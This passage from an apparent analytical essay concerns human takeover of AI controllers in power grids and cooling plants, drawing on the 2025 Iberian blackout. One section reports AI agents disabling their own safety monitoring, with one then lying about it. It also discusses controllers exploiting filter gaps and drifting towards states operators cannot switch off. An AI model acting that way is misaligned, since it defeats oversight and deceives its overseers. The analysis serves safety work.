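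- Their preferred baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. An agent then pays for a change once and has no reason to undo it later. This stops it from putting a rescued vase back in danger, but it also gives a grid controller no incentive to return to a familiar configuration.
- A large enough saving can outweigh any penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prefer penalties because a strict rule against irreversible changes would forbid an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. In infrastructure, an owner may well want a strict rule, and could use the penalty to choose among the actions that the rule allows.

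Comparing the grid with its starting state instead would restore the incentive to return, but it can make the agent interfere with changes it didn't cause. A grid controller might try to counteract the normal evening rise in demand because the rise moves the grid away from its state that morning. Krakovna and colleagues tested the options in small grid-like worlds with a simple learning agent, so their results show which incentives each design creates but not whether the calculation would work on a real plant.

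### DeepMind's cooling system

Google's data-centre cooling system is an early commercial example of several of these ideas. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms. The AI first discards actions it isn't confident about. It checks the rest against safety constraints the data centre's operators have defined, and the local control system then makes its own check.

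If the AI controller violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and does so smoothly to prevent sudden changes. It falls back on the on-site rules that ran the cooling before the AI did, and operators can switch to those rules at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Even so, the energy savings rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This gives some support to the view that owners can confine AI operation without losing most of its benefit. However, the savings are relative to the period before AI control, so we can't tell from them how much more energy the AI would have saved with a wider range.

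The two checks on each action don't test whether people could take over. A plant can satisfy every temperature limit and still be in a state that the on-site rules would struggle to hold. Gamble and Gao don't say whether Google tested the fallback from the most extreme states that its constraints allowed. The AI did find operating states that surprised the operators, such as one that used winter weather to produce colder water than normal. That particular state probably gave people more time to respond, because colder water takes longer to warm up.

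Gamble and Gao wrote that the AI's operating range would expand as the technology matured. If the range is meant to keep the system in states people can take over, better AI isn't a good enough reason to expand it. Google would first need a better fallback or evidence that its operators could handle the new states.

### Official guidance and time limits

In December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American agency that led the list of authors, advises owners to:

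- establish a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour
- set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's performance falls too low
- have failsafe mechanisms that revert to "traditional automation or manual" control
- add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their safety procedures
- limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

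The agencies warn that if AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want staff to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI's output against other sensors.

This advice is sensible but voluntary, and it includes no time limit for a takeover and no test of whether operators could complete one. The "known good state" is there partly so that owners know when to restore a system from a backup. Returning a grid to its reference topology is much harder than restoring software, because the grid can't jump straight to the old state and has to pass through every state in between. The suggested thresholds also concern the AI's performance, but an AI controller can perform very well in a state that people couldn't take over.

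Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) explain in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that the European Union's binding AI Act covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Where relevant, this includes building in constraints that the AI can't override. The overseers need the necessary competence, training and authority. According to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force that month postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

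Sharma and Pursiainen argue for "bounded autonomy", in which an AI system's freedom depends on the task. They would allow full automation for decisions that people are too slow to make, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, the AI could run the infrastructure while a person supervised. People would have to approve high-consequence actions in advance, including reconfiguring the infrastructure and restoring service, and would set the goals and limits in a crisis. They also cite recent international standards work on transferring control and verifying that people can control an AI system. From this they conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time.

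Human approval alone doesn't keep a system in a state people can take over. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people may approve decisions they can't properly evaluate, and that an organisation may have the authority to shut an AI system down but no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. An operator could approve ten reasonable changes to a grid and end up with a configuration that nobody could run without the AI controller.

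Grid operators already have rules that include the missing time limit, such as NERC's test of whether they could complete a remedy before a line's emergency rating runs out, and ERCOT's 425-second threshold for switching to emergency targets. Nuclear engineers go further, as in German design rules that require automatic systems to control a design-basis accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action.

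Regulators could combine these ideas by treating the loss of an AI controller as another contingency. The owner would have to show that if the controller stopped now and the worst single outage followed, operators could complete their plan before anything reached its limit. If the operators couldn't, the controller would have to use the time while it was still working to move the system to a safer state.

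### Testing the envelope

An owner who relies on an envelope needs evidence that its limits are set correctly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists what developers should report about a safety mechanism: the set of safe states, the states in which the system can stop, what the mechanism can control, its maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. The sensors matter because a faulty one could give wrong readings to both the AI controller and the filter that is supposed to check it. If the operators are the fallback, the maximum delay has to include the time they take to respond.

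The first tests can use simulated operators. A method from Shaik and Venkataraman's benchmark could be adapted for this. It saves a simulation's complete state, attempts a recovery from there, records whether the attempt succeeded and how many steps it took, and then restores the saved state. They used this method to label 44.9 million steps of robot activity, of which 28.3% were irrecoverable. For infrastructure, engineers could save states that an AI controller had chosen, remove the controller, and start a recovery program that simulates an operator by waiting ten minutes and then taking one action every two minutes.

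When the program finds a way back, a crew that is as fast and chooses as well could also recover from that state. The program might miss a way back that a better search would find. As long as the program isn't better than the crew, the method is therefore more likely to label too many states irrecoverable than too few, which is the safer mistake.

Real crews would then have to take over a sample of these states in a training simulator, without knowing when the AI controller would stop. These trials would measure how long operators take to notice the failure, understand the configuration and complete the first useful action. States near the edge of the envelope would be the most informative, because a small error in the estimated response time changes the result there.

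The number of trials matters too. If operators fail to recover a fraction p of the time, the chance that they succeed in n independent trials in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If operators failed 5% of the time, they would have a less than 5% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row. An owner would therefore need 59 successes without a failure to be reasonably confident that the true failure rate was below 5%, and 299 to be as confident that it was below 1%. Running that many trials with human operators would take a lot of simulator time, so simulated operators would have to do most of the screening. The trials would also need to cover the conditions in which the AI controller is likely to fail, such as storms, because even 299 successes in calm conditions wouldn't show how operators would do in those.

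Withdrawing the AI controller from the live system without warning would test things a simulator might miss, such as whether the alarm sounds, whether the fallback controller starts smoothly and whether the right person answers the phone. An owner couldn't responsibly use these drills to find the edge of the envelope, since a failure there could cause a blackout. The drills would have to start well inside it, with the AI controller ready to resume. Unplanned failures can provide similar evidence at no extra risk. Timing how operators respond to events like CAISO's market software disruptions would quickly produce realistic data.

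Owners would have to repeat the measurements, because operators who rarely run the system by hand are likely to get slower. If their response time on the stylized line rose from ten minutes to fifteen, the AI controller would have to limit the loading to 0.80 instead of 0.84, even if neither the line nor the controller had changed.

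## Costs, incentives and automatic fallback

A lower loading limit costs money in every hour when the line would otherwise have carried more power. On the stylized line from the heating example, lowering the limit from 0.95 to 0.80 cuts the flow by about 16% and gives operators 12.6 more minutes after an outage. Suppose this is also the 500 MW line that brings a city cheap power from a distant plant, and each megawatt-hour it carries saves €30.

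| Cap on loading | Power given up (MW) | Cost per hour | Minutes to limit after the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | €0 | 2.4 |
| 0.90 | 25 | €750 | 5.4 |
| 0.80 | 75 | €2,250 | 15.0 |
| 0.70 | 125 | €3,750 | no deadline |

A small reduction is poor value because the cap of 0.90 costs €750 an hour but doesn't help a crew that needs ten minutes. As the cap falls further, each extra minute costs less than the one before, and at 0.70 the line never overheats.

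### When the cap pays for itself

The value of the cap depends on how often the AI controller would fail together with the outage. For the damage from a failed takeover, we can borrow a figure from the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Spain's economy ministry put its economic impact at up to €800 million, according to the newspaper El Cronista. If the outage happens once a year on average, the cap of 0.80 is worth its price when

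q × €800,000,000 / 8,760 > €2,250

where q is the chance that the AI controller is out of action when the outage happens, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The cap pays for itself if q is above about 2.5%, or one outage in 40.

If the controller crashes twice a year for unrelated reasons, and operators need an hour each time to bring the loading down, q is only about 0.02%. The cap would then cost about a hundred times as much as it saved. But a storm can trip a line and also cut the controller's data feed, and an outage can put the grid in a state not covered in the controller's training. An owner who could tell when such joint failures were likely could apply the cap only in those hours and keep most of the savings. This is an argument against requiring the grid to be able to survive the loss of the AI controller plus the worst outage at all times.

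### What Spain paid for more margin

Since the blackout, Spain's transmission grid operator, Red Eléctrica, has kept more gas plants running than those selected in the electricity market, so that they can help control voltage. People chose this "reinforced operation" for an ordinary grid, but its cost shows what a country may pay to add safety margin quickly.

Red Eléctrica (2025) put the cost at €422 million from May to October 2025, or 2.34% of the electricity system's total costs. For a household that used 300 kWh a month, the cost came to about 3 cents a day in October. The consultancy NERA estimated it at about €1 billion up to January 2026, as cited in Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López's *El coste de la “operación reforzada”*. By July 2026, utilities and the employers' federation CEOE were complaining of an extra cost of €2,680 million, according to Economía Digital's *El sector eléctrico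 y CEOE critican un sobrecoste de 2.680 millones* (2026).

The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe what the grid would have cost without the measure. Overriding the market to keep the grid secure cost €724 million in 2021, €2,057 million in 2024 and €3,347 million in 2025, according to Red Eléctrica (2026). The company attributes only a minor part of the 2025 total to reinforced operation. Fernández Gómez and Mosquera López found that these security costs were €7.21 per megawatt-hour higher after the blackout than before. Their calculation only compares the months before and after the blackout, so it includes any increase that would have happened anyway.

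At the grid operator's figure of about €70 million a month, the measure would take a little over eleven months to cost as much as the ministry estimates the blackout did. At NERA's figure, it would take about seven. The extra margin would therefore have to prevent at least one such blackout a year to pay for itself in economic terms, which seems unlikely because Europe had never had a blackout of this kind before. However, the ministry's estimate leaves out harm to people.

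Gas plants are also an expensive source of this margin. In 2025, generators charged an average of €165 per megawatt-hour for the energy that Red Eléctrica needed for security, two and a half times the market price. Wind and solar farms can also help control voltage. By October 2026, Red Eléctrica had approved 15 GW of the 32.5 GW of renewables that could do this, and it was using less gas for security (Acosta, 2026, *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*). Even so, the total bill for operating services had risen by 38% to €4.75 billion by mid-November (El Periódico de la Energía, 2026, *Eléctricas y gran industria cifran en 4.750 millones el coste*).

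All electricity buyers share the cost of reinforced operation, and gas plants receive the money. Wind and solar producers lost €120 million as gas took a larger share of generation, according to Economía Digital's *El mecanismo antiapagón de Red Eléctrica le cuesta 120 millones* (2026). By contrast, the owner of an AI controller would pay for the cap every hour, while customers would suffer most of the damage from a blackout.

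### Drift towards the boundary

A margin is hard to defend when it costs money every hour and may not be needed for centuries. Suppose that the stylized line would run at 0.95 for 1,000 hours a year and that one outage in 40 also disables the AI controller. Without the cap, an accident would happen about once in 350 years, so the owner would save €2.25 million a year and have a 97% chance of avoiding an accident in the first decade.

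Cook and Rasmussen's model of drift towards the accident boundary explains how a margin can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. Raising the cap from 0.80 to 0.82 would shorten the time operators have by less than three minutes, and would probably look harmless for years.

If the flow that customers want rises by 3% a year, it will use up the difference between 0.80 and 0.95 within six years. The owner then has to build another line, buy more expensive local power or raise the cap. Competition adds to the pressure, because a data-centre company that gives operators more time by keeping its servers cooler than its rivals' has a higher electricity bill.

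Spain's grid seems to have drifted in this way before the blackout. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that voltages repeatedly exceeded their limits, which frequently caused protective devices to disconnect generators and customers. On 28 April, the number of scheduled power plants that could actively control voltage was the lowest of 2025. One had dropped out the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Iberdrola and Endesa, two utilities with an interest in who is blamed, paid for the review. But the mechanism is plausible, since a market that schedules the cheapest plants will leave out the expensive ones that also supply margin.

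Pressure to cut costs returned soon after the blackout. *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, partly because the company had used so much gas to stabilize the grid. *La CNMC fija en 251.454,84 euros los incentivos del operador eléctrico* (BOE sin paja, 2026) shows that the payment was only about €1.3 million below the initial estimate, but a cut for this reason discourages the operator from keeping a safety margin. The European Commission has also advised Spain to use fewer gas plants for reinforced operation, according to the consultancy EY. However, reinforced operation was still in place in mid-2026, so the margin remained, and some of the pressure has led to work on cheaper ways to control voltage.

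### Rules that hold a margin

Cook and Rasmussen's exceptions, commercial aviation and nuclear power, show that regulators can stop drift. Twin-engined airliners are a good example because regulators limit their recovery time. US rules require them to stay within 60 minutes' flying, on one engine, of an airport where they can land, unless the regulator has approved a longer time. From 1985 regulators allowed 120 minutes, and later 180 or more, but only for aircraft and airlines whose engines failed rarely enough.

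Shorter routes save fuel, so airlines had a strong reason to want the limit relaxed. Regulators relaxed it because of measured engine failure rates, which are much more informative than a record without crashes. A regulator could similarly let the owner raise an AI controller's cap when takeover trials showed that crews had become faster.

Spain's voltage rules were much weaker. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides from the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, summarizes the official investigation of the blackout. Spanish rules sometimes allowed 435 kV on lines where Portugal's limit was 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore obey the rules and still reach the voltage at which generators began to disconnect.

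Large conventional plants also had to provide the required voltage support at least 75% of the time, but they faced no economic penalty if they didn't, and several fell short. The expert panel made voluntary recommendations that Spain keep to 420 kV and that regulators use incentives and penalties to make companies comply.

### Controllers that work against their limits

An AI controller can also work against a limit, because it searches for the cheapest state it can reach and the limit rules out some of the savings. It can find the limit's weak points without understanding the limit. Suppose a controller compares 10,000 ways of running a grid on a busy evening. A thousand of them are outside the human-recoverable envelope, and these are the cheapest because they use the most margin. A filter that blocks 99% of such states still lets about ten through, and the controller picks the cheapest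 option left, which is one of those ten. The filter fails here even though it would do very well in a test on random states, so engineers should test it on the states that the controller picks.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its general-purpose AI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't count them among its most severe.

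This is weak evidence about the AI controllers that run plants today. A controller that can only choose twelve values for a set of chillers, or one of 219 switching actions, cannot edit its own filter. OpenAI's agents could change the monitoring software because their work was to change software. The incidents are more relevant to agents that might maintain a plant's control system. An agent told to reduce nuisance alarms could silence the alarm that alerts operators when the AI controller has stopped.

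An AI system may break a limit that it is only told to respect. It may misread the instruction, and if the limit is a penalty in its reward, a large enough saving can outweigh it. A separate program that checks every command avoids both problems, provided the AI controller can't change the program, its settings or its inputs. For example, if the checking program relies on the AI controller's own demand forecast, a bad forecast can cause it to approve a command that leads to a dangerous state.

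A protective device that disconnects an overloaded line is harder to get around. But it can't check whether operators would have ten minutes to act after the next outage, so it can't enforce the human-recoverable envelope.

### When switching the controller off is dangerous

Operators who distrust an AI controller can normally switch it off, but whether they should depends on whether people can take over the system in its current state. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the controller has a fault that will cause €10 million of damage. Leaving it on has an expected cost of €500,000. If people can take over, switching it off might cost €50,000 in lost savings, so they should do it. If people can't, switching it off might carry a 10% chance of an €800 million blackout, an expected cost of €80 million. Operators should then leave the controller on even if they are certain it has the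 fault, because the €10 million of damage is less than the expected cost of switching it off.

AI safety researchers worry that a system that pursues a goal may resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A plant controller could be hard to shut down even without resisting, if it saves money by running the plant in states that need its constant corrections. If shutdowns lowered its score in training, it might also learn to favour states in which operators are reluctant to switch it off. L2RPN agents can't learn this, because nobody switches them off during the game.

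For routine maintenance, operators can reasonably ask the controller to move the system to a safer state before shutting down. If they distrust the controller, they need something else to keep the system stable instead.

### Computers as the fallback for computers

The fallback can be another automatic system instead of a person. The X-29, an experimental American aircraft of the 1980s, was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it without computers, which adjusted its control surfaces up to 40 times a second. It had three digital flight computers and three analog backups. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the analog computers took over. The two X-29s flew more than 400 times without a crash.

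If infrastructure had a fallback this dependable, the argument about takeover would fail at its last step, because people would not inherit the state that the AI controller left. A fallback controller that needs one minute could also save the stylized line at loadings up to 0.98, compared with 0.84 for a crew that needs ten minutes. On the 500 MW line, the difference is 70 MW, worth €2,100 an hour.

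Red Eléctrica already uses conventional automation in this way. One of its measures for reducing security costs is SRAP, an automatic system that deals with overloads after a component fails, so the company has to hold back less power in advance. As with RTE's battery, if SRAP became unavailable, operators might be too slow to protect a line that carries more power because of it.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

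The blackout is a good test of where manual action is too slow, because people controlled the equipment that might have stopped it. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage. Spanish operators manually switched shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage when connected to the grid.

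Shortly after noon on 28 April, power began to swing back and forth across parts of the European grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, according to Power Magazine. These measures left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. By 12:32 the swings had subsided and the voltage had settled below 420 kV.

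| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
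| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses |

Many of the generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more disconnections. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators couldn't add the rest in time, because each manual switching operation needed a decision and some processing. They had 57 seconds before the first large disconnection, and then 22 seconds before the grid began to fall out of step.

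More staff would probably not have been enough. EPRI notes that operators had already carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning, and that rapid switching can outpace the software that predicts its effects. The panel found in simulations that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it recommended that grid companies control reactors automatically.

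So by 12:32 people probably could not have recovered the grid, even though its voltage was within limits. People had brought it to that state without an AI controller, partly through reasonable responses to an earlier problem. This supports the engineers who want to compare AI control with human operation as it actually is, and it supports automatic fallback for failures this fast.

Line overloads often develop more slowly. In the Czech Republic in July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line, and generation then fell unexpectedly. Overloads began to grow a couple of minutes after the line was lost (ENTSO-E, 2026). A crew might have time to act in such a case if it had a plan ready, but not if it first needed ten minutes to understand the grid.

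### What automatic fallback leaves unprotected

Spain and Portugal also had automatic fallback, and it worked as designed. When the frequency fell, it disconnected customers to restore the balance between generation and demand. That is the right response to a shortage of generation, but the cascade came from high voltage. EPRI warns that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse, because it lightens the load on the lines. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* reports the panel's finding that the grid would not have stayed synchronized even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in speed.

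The rules for classifying incidents weren't designed for such fast events either. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for only 16 seconds, according to the extract from the final report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). High voltage has to last more than 30 seconds to count as a violation.

An AI controller could make this problem worse by taking the grid into configurations the fallback's designers never considered. An owner with automatic fallback therefore still needs an envelope of states from which the fallback can recover. Engineers can test the fallback much more often than they can test a crew, because a computer doesn't get tired or anticipate the next trial.

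Backup computers also have to fail independently of each other. If each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a flight, and the failures are independent, all three fail once in a billion flights. If a software fault also disables all of them once in 100,000 flights, the chance of losing all three rises to about 1 in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher. Adding a fourth identical computer would barely reduce it.

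A shared fault of this kind destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its two navigation units ran the same software, which engineers had written for a rocket with a different flight path. Both units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other, when the same number became too large for the software to handle. The X-29's analog computers offered some protection against this because they didn't run the digital computers' software. Three copies of the same neural network would make the same mistakes in an unfamiliar state.

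Spain's many generators also shared weaknesses. Renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so when many of them reduced output together, the voltage rose. Some plants disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand, and some did so without waiting for a brief spike to pass. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected too, and grid operators could not see or control most of them.

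After the collapse, people had to restore the grid. Several attempts to restart Spanish regions from their own power plants failed, and engineers had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Voice communications failed at some distribution companies and power plants. Spain's transmission grid was not fully working again until about 4 a.m., more than 15 hours after the collapse. The panel recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years.

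If an automatic fallback held a system steady, operators would still have to take over before its batteries or other reserves ran out. If engineers design the fallback to finish in one of a few known states, crews can practise taking over from each.
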